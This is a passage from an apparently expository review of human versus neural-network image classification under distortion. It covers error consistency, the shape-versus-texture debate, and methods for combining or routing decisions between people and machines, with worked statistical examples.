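| Images | People's accuracy | ResNet-50's accuracy | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 77.5% | 18% | 0.12 |
| Edges | 87.2% | 14% | 0.05 |
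| Silhouettes | 75.4% | 54% | 0.55 |

On cue conflict images, ResNet-50 reached more than half of the highest possible kappa. On edge images, no pattern of errors could have produced a high kappa. The low kappas mostly reflect the network's much lower accuracy compared with people, so they add little to the accuracy results.

Silhouettes are a fairer test because people and networks are closer in accuracy on them. On silhouettes, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were more consistent with people, although part of that trend may come from a smaller accuracy gap. On edges and cue conflict images, higher ImageNet accuracy made no difference to consistency. On ordinary photographs, the more accurate networks were less consistent with people, but the human answers came from only two people.

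The high consistency between networks is harder to dismiss. It suggests that a second network of this kind adds relatively few new correct answers.

### Stronger models on LAION-C

On LAION-C, Li and colleagues found error consistencies between people and models ranging from 0 to 0.4. Older models had covered about the same range on older images. They conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more like people, and suggest that the best models reach higher accuracy by using cues that people don't.

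The accuracy gap affects these results too, but now because the best models are more accurate than people. If average accuracies applied at every distortion level, EVA02's lead of about 40 points over the average person on Luminance Checkerboard would limit kappa to about 0.14. The limit would be about 0.28 on Geometric Shapes and about 0.94 on Mosaic, where the two were nearly equal in accuracy. These figures are rough because the gap varies between levels. A model can therefore become less consistent with people by correcting errors that people still make, even if it continues to find the same images hard. Mosaic and Vertical Lines, where the accuracies are closer, are better for studying differences in strategy.

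Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals for their kappas. With about 300 images per person for each distortion and a kappa of 0.5, one person's interval would be more than 0.2 wide, although averaging over several people would narrow it.

### Moderate and severe distortion

Xu and colleagues ranked their 31 models separately under moderate and severe distortion, which correspond to the near and far regimes on their scale of human difficulty. For each model, they averaged error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divided the result by the same average for pairs of people. A ratio of 1 would mean the model agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other.

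| Distortion | Models most aligned with people | Models less aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Vision-language models and convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
| Severe | Vision-language models and vision transformers | Convolutional networks |

Vision-language models were the most consistently aligned with people overall, but no model reached the human level. Under moderate distortion, several models came close to that level on misclassification agreement alone, so some distorted images seem to mislead people and models in the same way.

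Under moderate distortion, vision transformers made errors that matched people's poorly, even though they were often more accurate than convolutional networks. Xu and colleagues suggest that mildly distorted images still contain both shape and texture, so a network that relies on texture can give the same answers as a person who relies on shape. People may also use texture when the outline is harder to see.

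Under severe blur and uniform noise, the error consistency between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero. Much of that drop may again come from the difference in their accuracy. For example, at a noise width of 0.35 in the 2018 experiments, people were 45.6% accurate and a clean-trained ResNet-50 was 6.2% accurate, which limits kappa to about 0.15. Dividing by the human ratio doesn't remove this effect, because two people don't differ this much in accuracy.

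The tests behind the table treat models as the units of analysis, so they don't show how well the rankings would hold for other people. The categories are also slightly inconsistent, because Xu and colleagues group EfficientNet, a convolutional design, with the vision transformers. The three groups differ in both training data and design, so the study can't show which of these causes the differences in their results.

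Under moderate distortion, people tended to miss the same images, which suggests that some photographs are harder than others, but their errors varied more from person to person when distortion was severe. Xu and colleagues also compared which categories people confused, and found that these confusions were more alike between conditions of similar difficulty than between conditions with the same type of distortion. Some of that similarity may come from the small number of errors in the easier conditions.

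### Is texture the cause?

The best-known explanation for the differences is that networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues argued this in 2019 in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, the source of the cue conflict images. They used neural style transfer to give an object from one category the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. People chose the shape's category 77.5% of the time, whereas the sixteen networks in the 2020 study did so 12% to 27% of the time.

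If networks depend on texture, they should fail where a distortion destroys fine texture but leaves the outline visible, and people should do better. This explanation also fits a result from the 2020 study, which measured shape bias, the share of answers that follow the shape among those that follow either the shape or the texture. As shape bias rose from 21.4% to 81.4% across networks, their error consistency with people on cue conflict images rose from 0.068 to 0.195. But following the shape counts as correct on these images, so a network with more shape bias also has accuracy closer to people's, which raises its highest possible kappa.

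Burgert and colleagues dispute the explanation. They object that the textures in cue conflict images also contained colours and pieces of outline. The texture often covered the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture received more evidence for the texture's category. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

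They also make a more basic objection, that the cue that determines a network's answer when two cues conflict may not be the one it needs most in ordinary pictures. Their own experiment, with 20 people and 800 photographs, therefore weakened one cue at a time. People answered with written category names. The researchers disrupted local shape by cutting each picture into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the tiles, which leaves the texture inside each tile intact. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.

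The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and some of the networks kept.

| | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| EfficientNet | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 63.6% | 92.1% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 75.8% | 94.9% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy on shuffled tiles, which should not have happened if it needed only texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, the outlines of an object's parts. The modern version has the same design but kept more than twice as much accuracy, so training accounts for much of the weakness. The choice of training data also matters, as losing texture reduced accuracy much more in networks trained on satellite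 and aerial pictures, presumably because texture distinguishes a field from a housing estate.

But the experiment didn't remove shape and texture equally. At nearly the same settings, Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the shuffling left about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have hurt the networks more. Shuffling also creates false edges between tiles and breaks up any texture pattern larger than a tile. The researchers acknowledge that they could only reduce each cue, not remove it, and that their methods may introduce artefacts.

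People and machines also still differ in how much they rely on texture. When the filter removed part of it, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%.

The two experiments are compatible, because a network could need local shape to recognise most photographs and still follow texture when shape and texture conflict. The 2025 results do rule out the simple version of the theory, in which convolutional networks ignore shape. They don't establish why people and machines miss different images, since Burgert and colleagues compared accuracies and didn't measure error consistency. CLIP-type models provide the closest thing to a link, because they were most like people in that experiment and also ranked highly for error consistency in the analyses by Klein and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues. Those two analyses used the same human answers, so they count as roughly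 one piece of evidence.

### What low overlap means for a team

In the table of 100 images, the person, the machine or both are right on 95. A team that always knew whose answer to accept would score 95%, five points more than the machine alone. If the person had also missed every image the machine missed, the team could not have scored above 90%. If their accuracies stay the same, a team can gain more when the person and the machine miss fewer of the same images.

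But kappa doesn't show who is right on a particular image. The person and the machine differ on 20 images in the table, and the machine is right on 15 of them. With no other information, the best policy is to always accept the machine's answer, which gives 90% accuracy and makes no use of the person's answers.

A low kappa doesn't guarantee much room for improvement either. On cue conflict images, the average accuracies and the kappa of 0.068 imply that ResNet-50 was right and a person wrong on only about 2% of images. Two people had a much higher kappa of 0.331, yet the second person would have been right and the first wrong on about 12% of images. Another person could therefore have corrected more of a person's errors on those images than the network could, even though the network's errors overlapped less with the first person's by this measure.

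## Combining a person's answer with a machine's

In the earlier table of 100 images, only the machine is right on 15 and only the person is right on 5. To do better than the machine working alone, a team needs some sign of which answer is more likely to be right on each of these 20 images.

Confidence can provide that sign. Suppose the machine's confidence is low on 6 of the 20 images, and the person is right on 4 of those and the machine on 2. Using the person's answer on these 6 images and the machine's on all the others gives 75 + 13 + 4 = 92 correct answers, two more than the machine alone. But if the machine's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy and is low on 8 of the 20, the machine will typically be right on 6 of those and the person on 2, so the same rule will give only 75 + 9 + 2 = 86. For the combination to work well, the person and the machine therefore need to make different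 errors, and at least one of them needs to be more confident when right than when wrong.

Kerrigan and colleagues point out that a weighted vote between a person and a machine can never be more accurate than the better of the two, because the one with more weight wins every disagreement.

Researchers use the word complementarity for teams that outperform the alternatives, but they disagree about which alternatives count. Kerrigan and colleagues require the team to beat both the person alone and the machine alone. Steyvers and colleagues require a person and a machine to beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. This second test is usually harder to pass, because adding another opinion of any kind tends to help.

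### A model with hidden scores

Steyvers and colleagues built a statistical model of how people and networks label the noisy photographs in ImageNet-16H. It describes each image in five steps:

1. The person and the machine each have a hidden score for each of the sixteen labels. The correct label has a higher score on average, and the size of this advantage can differ between the two sides.
2. The two sides' scores for the same label are correlated, so a photograph that misleads one tends to mislead the other.
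3. A formula turns each side's scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The machine's sixteen probabilities are its visible output, but the person's stay hidden.
4. The person picks a label, usually the one with the highest hidden probability. Some randomness allows for slips.
5. The person rates their confidence as low, medium or high, depending on the hidden probability of the chosen label. This step also has some randomness.

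To combine two real answers, a program draws many combinations of true label and hidden scores that could plausibly have produced the machine's probabilities and the person's label and rating. The team's answer is the true label that appears most often in these draws.

Suppose the machine gives "bear" 55% and "dog" 35%, and the person answers "dog". If the person's confidence is high, "dog" probably had a high hidden score. That would be unusual for a picture of a bear, so the team is likely to answer "dog". If the person's confidence is low, the team may keep the machine's answer, "bear".

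The program first has to learn the model's parameters from images with known labels. The researchers fitted the model on three quarters of the images, tested it on the remaining quarter, and repeated this until they had tested it on every quarter. They used one set of parameters for all the people because each person had labelled only a few images, so the model can't account for differences in reliability between people.

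### When a mixed pair wins

Steyvers and colleagues derive the accuracy of an ideal pair from a single number, r:

accuracy = ∫ Φ(x)¹⁵ φ(x − r) dx

Here φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of it that lies below x. The integral gives the chance that the correct label's score, drawn from a bell curve centred on r, is higher than the scores of all fifteen wrong labels, each drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Accuracy always rises with r, so the pair with the largest r is the most accurate.

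Let a_H and a_M be the average scores that the person and the machine give the correct label, with wrong labels averaging zero, and let σ be the standard deviation of the scores. The ratio a/σ is a side's discriminability, or how well it separates the correct label from the others. With ρ as the correlation between the two members of a pair:

- Two people: r = (a_H/σ) × √(2 / (1 + ρ_HH))
- Two machines: r = (a_M/σ) × √(2 / (1 + ρ_MM))
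- A person and a machine: r = (1/σ) × √((a_H² + a_M² − 2ρ_HM × a_H × a_M) / (1 − ρ_HM²))

For their theoretical predictions, the researchers set the correlations at 0.33 for a person and a network, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two different networks, roughly the values their model inferred from the data. The table shows the formulas' results for people and machines that are each right 75% of the time.

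| | r, relative to a single member | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One person or one machine | 1 | 75% |
| Two machines | 1.08 | 80% |
| Two people | 1.11 | 82% |
| A person and a machine | 1.23 | 88% |

At equal skill, the mixed pair performs best because its members are the least correlated, so it can match two people even with a somewhat weaker machine. If x is the machine's discriminability as a share of the person's, a mixed pair performs as well as two people when x² − 0.66x − 0.10 = 0, which gives x = 0.79. A machine with 80% of a person's discriminability therefore helps that person slightly more than a second person would. For a person who is right 75% of the time, a machine that is right just over 58% of the time is a better partner than a second person with the same 75% accuracy.

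The same calculation for a strong machine gives 0.72, so combining its answer with a person's works better than combining it with a second machine's if the person has more than 72% of the machine's discriminability.

Under these two limits, a person who is right 75% of the time forms a winning mixed pair with a machine that is between about 58% and 94% accurate. Steyvers and colleagues describe the range of skill differences as relatively narrow, a description that fits better when accuracy is high. For example, a person who is right 95% of the time needs a machine that is at least 84% accurate.

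The break-even point of 0.79 is fairly stable. At the lowest noise level, the model's estimated correlations are about 0.4 for mixed pairs and 0.7 for pairs of people, which also give 0.79. But if the person's and the machine's scores were uncorrelated, the break-even point would fall to 0.48, and a machine that was right only 32% of the time would be as useful as a second person.

### When a partner adds nothing

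The formula for a mixed pair can also be written as:

r² = (a_H² + (a_M − ρ_HM × a_H)² / (1 − ρ_HM²)) / σ²

The first term is what the person achieves alone, and the second is what the machine adds. The second term is never negative, so in theory an ideal pair is never worse than the person alone or, by symmetry, the machine alone.

The machine adds nothing to the person's answer when a_M equals ρ_HM × a_H. With a correlation of 0.33, this happens when the machine has 33% of the person's discriminability. If the person is right 75% of the time, such a machine doesn't help even though it is right 21% of the time, more than three times the chance level.

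For even weaker machines, the formula implies that more correlation makes the team better. A very weak machine's score contains little information about the correct label, but if it is distorted in the same way as the person's score, the team can use it to estimate the distortion and subtract it. This correction requires knowing the correlation precisely, so it probably has little practical value.

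All of these results assume that the team has the person's and the machine's scores for every label, as well as the correct parameters. In practice, the person gives only one label and a rough confidence rating, and the parameters have to be estimated from limited data. A real team can therefore do worse than the ideal one, and may even do worse than its better member.

### Team accuracy on noisy photographs

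The table shows how the mixed pairs performed in practice. The team figures come from Steyvers and colleagues and are averages over five networks. The individual accuracies were calculated earlier from the error rates in Kerrigan and colleagues.

| Phase noise (degrees) | Person alone | VGG-19 alone | Team, labels only | Team, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0% | 88.9% | 89.5% | 93.3% |
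| 95 | 85.9% | 87.4% | 85.8% | 90.6% |
| 110 | 77.0% | 84.5% | 76.9% | 85.0% |
| 125 | 60.2% | 77.9% | 63.6% | 74.8% |

The full model beats the person by 3 points at the lowest noise level and by almost 15 at the highest. But at the highest level, VGG-19 alone is 3 points better than the average team. So someone who already has a good network should compare it with a team that includes that network. The two papers may also have fine-tuned their networks by different amounts, so small gaps between the columns mean little.

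The "labels only" team does about as well as a person alone except at the highest noise level, so adding only the machine's label usually helps little. The full model adds the machine's confidence, the person's confidence, and an error model that corrects for the mistakes each tends to make with particular labels. At 125 degrees, removing the machine's confidence from the full model lowers performance by 4.7 points, removing the error model lowers it by 2.6, and removing the person's confidence lowers it by 1.0. The machine's confidence contains more information than the person's because the machine gives a probability for all sixteen labels, while the person gives only one of three ratings.

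In a regression over all noise levels, machine confidence also had the largest effect. It multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.29, compared with 1.11 for each of the other two factors. The confidence intervals are far too narrow, though, because the regression treats 1,152,000 results as separate observations when they come from fewer than 29,000 human answers, each used with five networks and eight versions of the model.

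The researchers also tested their definition of complementarity in 320 comparisons, covering four noise levels, four amounts of fine-tuning and 20 pairings of networks. Pairs of a person and a machine tended to win when the two were about equally accurate, as the theory predicts. The main exception at low noise was AlexNet, the weakest network, which did not always beat two people when paired with a person.

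Some photographs show why mixed pairs work. On several, all six people had low confidence in their answers and at most one was right, but at least four of the five networks were correct. On others, all six people were right and highly confident, but at most one network was correct.

### A confusion matrix and calibrated probabilities

Kerrigan and colleagues use a much simpler method that doesn't need the person's confidence. It summarises the person in a confusion matrix, a table of how often people give each label for each true category. It then multiplies each of the machine's probabilities by the matching entry:

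P(true label is j) = (chance that a person says i when the truth is j) × (machine's probability for j) / (sum of the same product over all labels)

Here i is the label the person gave. As an invented example, suppose the person says "dog", and people say "dog" for 80% of dogs, 8% of bears and 1% of everything else.

| True label | Machine's probability | Chance of "dog" | Product | Team's probability |
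|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.0624 | 30% |
| Dog | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.1440 | 70% |
| Other | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | Under 1% |

The team answers "dog". If the machine had given "bear" 90% and "dog" 6%, the team would have answered "bear", with a probability of 60%. The reliability of the team's answer therefore depends on how accurate the machine's probabilities are, and neural networks tend to be overconfident.

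For this reason, the method first calibrates the machine. A calibrated machine is right on 70% of the images it classifies with 70% confidence, and likewise for other values. Kerrigan and colleagues use temperature scaling, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A T above 1 makes the machine less confident without changing its first choice, so its accuracy stays the same.

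The team's accuracy changes with the network's confidence. The researchers made versions of one VGG-19 network that gave the same answers with different amounts of confidence. When the network was extremely confident, the team's error rate approached the network's, because the person could rarely change the outcome. When it was extremely unsure, the team's error rate approached the person's. The team was more accurate with the calibrated version than with either extreme.

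At the lowest noise level, a person and VGG-19 together had an error rate of 6.6%, well below that of either alone. The method also worked on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 tiny pictures in ten categories, where the person misclassified 4.6% of images, the network ResNet-164 6.1%, and the team 2.9%.

With as few as ten labelled images to learn from, the person and network together outperformed either alone. Ten images can't fill a 16 × 16 confusion matrix, so the method starts by assuming that people are equally accurate in every category and about as accurate as the network was on its training images. It then uses the labelled images to adjust the matrix and set T. Ten labels would probably be too few to reveal whether people are much worse at some categories than others. A version of the method can learn without true labels by using more human answers instead.

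The machine's probabilities are essential here too. When the researchers kept only the machine's first choice, the method never learned to combine the answers usefully on CIFAR-10H and needed many labelled images to do so on ImageNet-16H. Combining two networks, one of which gave only labels as a person would, also often failed to beat the better network. Kerrigan and colleagues suspect that the two networks' predictions were too similar.

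### Weighting each member's confidence

Yáñez and colleagues simplify the approach differently, using logistic regression. With two possible labels, say cat and dog, the formula is:

log-odds of "cat" = β₀ + β_H × x_H + β_M × x_M

The size of x is a member's confidence, and its sign is positive for "cat" and negative for "dog". The fitted weights β reflect how accurate and how well calibrated each member is. For example, a person says "cat" with confidence 1 and the machine says "dog" with confidence 0.9. If β₀ is 0, β_H is 0.8 and β_M is 3, the log-odds of "cat" are 0.8 − 2.7 = −1.9, which gives an 87% probability of "dog". If the person's confidence is 3 instead, the probability of "dog" drops to 57%. A multinomial version of the regression handles sixteen labels.

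This method can handle any number of members. It also took only seconds on a separate task, in which people and language models predicted the results of neuroscience studies. The researchers estimate that the Bayesian model would have taken 12 to 13 days.

| Noise | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 80 degrees | Logistic and Bayesian methods, person and machine | No significant difference (p = 0.32) |
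| 80 degrees | Logistic and Bayesian methods, two machines | Logistic method better (p < 0.001) |
| 125 degrees | Teams of one or two machines, with and without a person | Adding a person always helped (p < 0.0001) |

The result at 125 degrees is notable because most of the machines beat people there. It also partly resolves the concern about the average team in the previous table, since every machine-only team improved when a person was added. The p-values are less reliable because the tests treat the teams as independent units of analysis, although all the teams draw on the same five networks and the same human answers.

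The researchers then removed confidence by giving every answer the same weight. This had no significant effect on human-machine teams at a noise level of 125 degrees, and it improved machine-only teams. That seems to contradict Steyvers and colleagues, who found a drop of almost 5 points at the same noise level when they removed the machine's confidence.

Several differences could explain the conflict. The logistic method appears to use only a machine's confidence in its chosen label, so removing confidence takes less information from it than from a model that uses all sixteen probabilities. Multinomial regression can also learn which member is more reliable for each label, which would let a team beat its better member even without confidence. Finally, a comparison of about fifteen teams with fifteen others could easily miss a difference of a few points, because the teams vary so much in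 accuracy.

Confidence mattered more in the neuroscience task, in which people and language models had to tell a real abstract from an altered one. People were right on 82% of their high-confidence answers and 63% of their low-confidence ones. When answers were combined without using confidence, teams that included a person no longer clearly beat teams of only language models.

A combined system can also give a short list of labels instead of a single answer. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tested this on ImageNet-16H at two noise levels. Lists that combined human and machine answers were better than people's own lists and shorter than the machine's.

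### A calibrated machine in an uncalibrated team

Someone using a team's answer may also want to know how far to trust it. Kerrigan and colleagues found that combining a person's answer with a machine's usually reduces the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On CIFAR-10H, this gap was 3.0 points for a network called ResNet-110, after they had calibrated it with ten labelled images, and 1.3 points for the team.

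A good average can hide errors within groups of images. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a person and a machine each start out calibrated for their own way of grouping images, an ideal combination of the two stays calibrated for the machine's groups but generally not for the person's.

This is because the person's label leaves out most of what the person knows. Someone may say "dog" both for a clear picture, where they would be right 95% of the time, and for a murky one, where they would be right half the time. If the machine doesn't distinguish the two pictures either, the team has to give "dog" the same probability for both, which is too low for the clear picture and too high for the murky one. The proof assumes the person gives only a label. A confidence rating, like those Steyvers and colleagues collected, could recover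 some of the lost information.

The confusion-matrix method also assumes that, once the true label is known, the person's answer and the machine's probabilities are independent. But both are based on the same picture, so the method can count the same evidence twice. Suppose a machine has used everything visible in the picture and correctly gives "dog" 80% and "cat" 20%. A person who names dogs and cats correctly 80% of the time then says "dog". The formula raises the probability of "dog" to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 94%, but it should stay at 80% because the person's answer adds no new information.

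Double counting harms the team's confidence more than its accuracy. In the hidden-score model, two equally skilled members should get equal weight whatever their correlation, so ignoring the correlation doesn't change the team's answer. Even if the machine has only 79% of the discriminability of a person who is 75% accurate, ignoring a correlation of 0.33 would lower the team's accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. This helps explain why Kerrigan and colleagues' method works well despite an assumption that is unlikely to be exactly true.

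Nalisnick and colleagues also tested the method on ImageNet-16H, combining human labels with versions of VGG-19 at many temperatures. The best-calibrated version never produced the best team. They repeated the test on pictures of skin lesions, using simulated people. The best-calibrated machine produced the best team when the simulated person saw only the patient's age and sex and the location of the lesion, but not when the simulated person saw the same picture as the machine. This fits the explanation that double counting comes from shared evidence.

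These results don't necessarily conflict with the earlier finding that calibration helps. Kerrigan and colleagues compared a calibrated network with very overconfident and very underconfident ones, while Nalisnick and colleagues tried many settings in between. The best setting may leave the network slightly overconfident or underconfident. With enough labelled images, it seems sensible to choose the temperature that gives the team the highest accuracy instead of the one that best calibrates the machine.

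In the ImageNet-16H test, the "human" label for each image was drawn at random from about six people's answers. The test therefore shows how the method works with a typical answer, but not how it works with one consistent person.

### A claimed limit on what teams can do

Guo and colleagues claim that some two-member teams can't beat their better member under any rule based on the members' answers and confidence. For questions with two possible answers, they say this happens when the correlation between the members' errors is above a certain threshold. If both members are equally accurate, the threshold is roughly equal to their accuracy, so two members who are each right 80% of the time could not gain anything from combining their answers if their errors had a correlation above about 0.8.

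The mathematics doesn't support this. Guo and colleagues' general formula for the threshold reduces to a²/(1 − a) when the members have the same accuracy, a. That gives 0.5 at 50% accuracy, as claimed, but 3.2 at 80%, which is above the maximum possible correlation of 1. They say the formula is exact only near chance, but they still apply the simple rule to members who are right 75% or 80% of the time. Their formula for the best possible team accuracy is also wrong in at least one case. It gives 75% for two members who guess independently between two answers, but no rule could do better than 50%.

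The impossibility claim also fails under their own assumptions. In their model, a member's confidence score shows exactly how much evidence that member has, so a rule could add up the evidence from both. If the members are equally skilled, the combined evidence gives more accurate answers than either member alone whenever the correlation between their evidence is below 1. The gain can be very small, such as about half a percentage point when each member is 75% accurate and the correlation is 0.9.

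Their data fit this better than a strict limit. Among 4,000 pairs of people and machines on ImageNet-16H, those below the threshold gained 4.2 points on average, and those above it gained 0.3, with a confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.8. So teams gain less when their members make the same mistakes, but a hard cut-off remains unproven. For more than two labels, they divide the threshold by the square root of one less than the number of labels, which gives 0.19 for sixteen. This extension has the same problems, although they report that it closely matches the data.

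### Stronger machines

The networks in these image experiments all have older designs. The formulas from Steyvers and colleagues can roughly estimate whether it would still be useful to pair a person with EVA02, which beat the average person on all six LAION-C distortions. The table converts the average accuracies reported earlier into discriminability. A person with more than 72% of EVA02's discriminability should improve its results more than a second machine as strong as EVA02 would.

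| Distortion | Average person | EVA02 | Person's discriminability relative to EVA02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 53.6% | 96% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.2% | 90% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 58.2% | 79% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 40.6% | 76% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 93.6% | 53% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 76.4% | 50% |

By this estimate, a person would be a better partner than another machine for the first four distortions, though only slightly better for Stickers, and a worse one for the last two. The calculation uses correlations from older networks and averages over five distortion levels, so only the larger differences are very trustworthy. If EVA02's scores correlate more closely with people's than the older networks' scores did, a person would be less useful than the table suggests.

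Combining answers has produced smaller gains in studies of newer models on other kinds of task than it did in the image experiments. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a simple combination of human and machine answers scored 69.3%, against 68.9% for the machine alone. The machine was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the items. The machine was about as confident when wrong as when right, so those items could not be identified from its confidence.

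*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in forecasting. According to its theory, a team can gain only if human and machine errors are correlated in a particular way, and current models did not naturally show that pattern. Prompts meant to make a model's errors run opposite to people's had little effect.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found more room for improvement, using 3,957 items from six areas related to AI safety. The machine alone was right on 65.3% of items, and groups of people were right on a further 12.7% of items, so choosing perfectly between them would have scored 78.0%. With perfect choice, pairing people with either Sonnet or Gemini would also have beaten pairing the two models with each other. This resembles the advantage of human-machine pairs on noisy photographs, but the methods the researchers tried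 did not consistently raise accuracy.

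## Dividing images between people and machines, and giving advice

Combining a person's answer with a machine's means paying someone to look at every image. Routing is cheaper because it sends each image to either the person or the machine, but it depends on knowing which images the person would handle better.

### Routing by distortion level

The accuracy curves suggest a simple rule in which the machine decides below the crossover level and a person decides above it. In the invented example with four noise levels, the person would get the images with moderate and strong noise.

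Suppose a company has 1,000 images, 250 at each of the four levels. Each wrong answer costs €2 and each human decision costs €0.10.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Human decisions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine only | 63% | 0 | €740 |
| Person only | 63% | 1,000 | €840 |
| Person for moderate and strong noise | 66.5% | 500 | €720 |
| Same rule, every level judged one step too mild | 65% | 250 | €725 |
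| Same rule, every level judged one step too strong | 65.5% | 750 | €765 |

Routing saves €20 if the system judges the noise correctly. If it judges every image one step too noisy, it also sends people the slightly noisy images, on which they do worse than the machine, and the company would do better using only the machine. Judging the noise too mild costs much less here, because the machine then keeps images on which it is only six points behind people.

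The best switching point also depends on the cost of human time. At 10 cents per decision, using a person is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 5 errors per 100 images, which requires a five-point lead in accuracy over the machine. With linear interpolation between the tested noise levels, the person reaches that lead at a noise width of 0.19, although the accuracy curves cross at 0.14. At 20 cents per decision, the person would need a ten-point lead, which they never reach, so the machine would classify every image.

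A new kind of distortion can reduce accuracy far more than a misjudged distortion level. In the 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, the network trained on uniform noise was much more accurate than people on images with that noise, but performed at chance on images with salt-and-pepper noise. A system that mistook salt-and-pepper noise for uniform noise would therefore assign the network images on which it performs at chance, when people would probably get nearly half of them right.

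### Whether a model can identify the distortion

Routing images by distortion level requires identifying both the type of distortion and its strength. *DistortBench* tests 18 vision-language models on this task, using 27 types of distortion at five levels. Each of its 13,500 questions shows a distorted picture without the original and offers four combinations of type and level as answers, such as "Gaussian blur, level 3".

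The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, chose correctly 61.9% of the time, and GPT-5.4 51.6%. Three people with experience in imaging answered 256 of the questions. Their majority vote was right 65.7% of the time (confidence interval 59.4% to 71.5%), and their average individual score was 60.2%. The majority score leaves out 23 pictures on which no two people agreed. Counting those as wrong would lower it to about 60%, so the test doesn't establish that people do better than the best model.

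| Distortion level | People's vote | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very mild) | 61.9% | 64.7% |
| 2 | 53.8% | 55.7% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 54.4% |
| 4 | 63.8% | 61.8% |
| 5 (very strong) | 77.2% | 73.0% |

The model did worst at levels 2 and 3. This could hurt routing, because mistakes about the level matter most near the crossover, which may well lie in the middle of the range. Models also underestimated the level more often than they overestimated it, and underestimating was the cheaper mistake in the cost example.

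These scores may even overstate the models' ability. One wrong option has the right type but the wrong level, another has the right level but the wrong type, and a third has both wrong. The correct answer is therefore usually the only option that shares its type with one option and its level with another, so a model could often work it out without seeing the picture, though the low scores suggest that the models seldom did.

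The benchmark also tests for more than most cameras need. An operator who knows the problem is low light could probably get a better estimate than a general-purpose model's by training a small network to estimate the noise or by reading the camera's exposure settings. Neither method would help much with an unexpected distortion, or with several distortions at once, which the benchmark doesn't cover.

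### Routing by the machine's confidence

A system can use the machine's confidence instead of estimating the distortion. If a well-calibrated machine has 70% confidence in its answers on some images, and a person would be right on 80% of them, the person's ten-point lead justifies the cost in the earlier example. The machine should classify an image itself once its confidence exceeds 75%.

*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* tested this kind of rule on small, undistorted photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. The thirteen networks classified 84.5% to 90.0% of the images correctly, and the three sets of human labels were correct for about 82%. A network with standard training was 85.0% accurate alone. Giving its low-confidence images to a person added 5.1 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the best second network and 8.2 for a majority vote of three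 people.

A person less accurate than the network could still help because the networks did much worse on images where their confidence was low, while people did only slightly worse on those images. Always picking the right answer when either the person or the network had it would have added 10.9 points, so the simple rule achieved nearly half of the possible gain.

The gains would probably differ elsewhere, for several reasons. The researchers trained the networks on labels that contained human mistakes. Networks trained on correct labels do far better on CIFAR-10, which leaves fewer errors for a person to correct. The people also made many more errors than those in CIFAR-10H, who misclassified 4.6% of similar pictures. Some of these errors were probably careless, so more careful people might have produced larger gains. The researchers also compared confidence thresholds by their accuracy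 on the test images, which tends to make the best threshold look slightly better than it is.

Noise that lowers the machine's confidence can also make the object harder for a person to see, so human accuracy may fall too. A network may also be confidently wrong about an image with an unfamiliar distortion and keep it instead of passing it to a person. An operator can reduce this risk by calibrating the network separately at each known distortion level, but not for distortions that are absent from the calibration images.

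### When the person can only say yes or no

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, also routed images by confidence, but asked participants whether the machine's label was right instead of asking them to name the object. Participants saw the label and the machine's confidence in it, sometimes with an explanation. Averaged across four classifiers, adding people raised accuracy by 2.11 points on ImageNet photographs and 0.02 points on photographs of 200 bird species.

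The results for one classifier, ResNet-50, show why the two gains were so different. The fourth row is calculated from the other reported figures.

| | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence below which a person decided | 45% | 55% |
| Share of images sent to people | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| People's yes-or-no accuracy | 84.6% | 59.3% |
| Accuracy of rejecting all these labels | About 63% | About 61% |
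| Gain from adding people | 2.5 points | 0.1 points |

The reported accuracy of the machine alone is consistent with a rule that accepts labels above the threshold and rejects those below it. People were much better than automatic rejection at judging everyday objects but no better at judging birds, which most people presumably couldn't identify.

A team in which a person can only accept or reject the machine's label can't name more images correctly than the machine does alone, because rejected images are left without a label. The person can still catch mistakes, which is useful if rejected images go to an expert but not if the system has to act on an answer immediately.

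The size of the gain is also uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues showed people equal numbers of right and wrong labels. As a result, only 10% of the low-confidence ImageNet trials for ResNet-50 (47 of 455) had a correct label, compared with about 37% of low-confidence images in the full collection. The accuracy of the human-machine team is based on people's results on this mixture. On birds, people were much better at accepting right labels than at rejecting wrong ones, so a realistic mixture would probably have made them look more useful.

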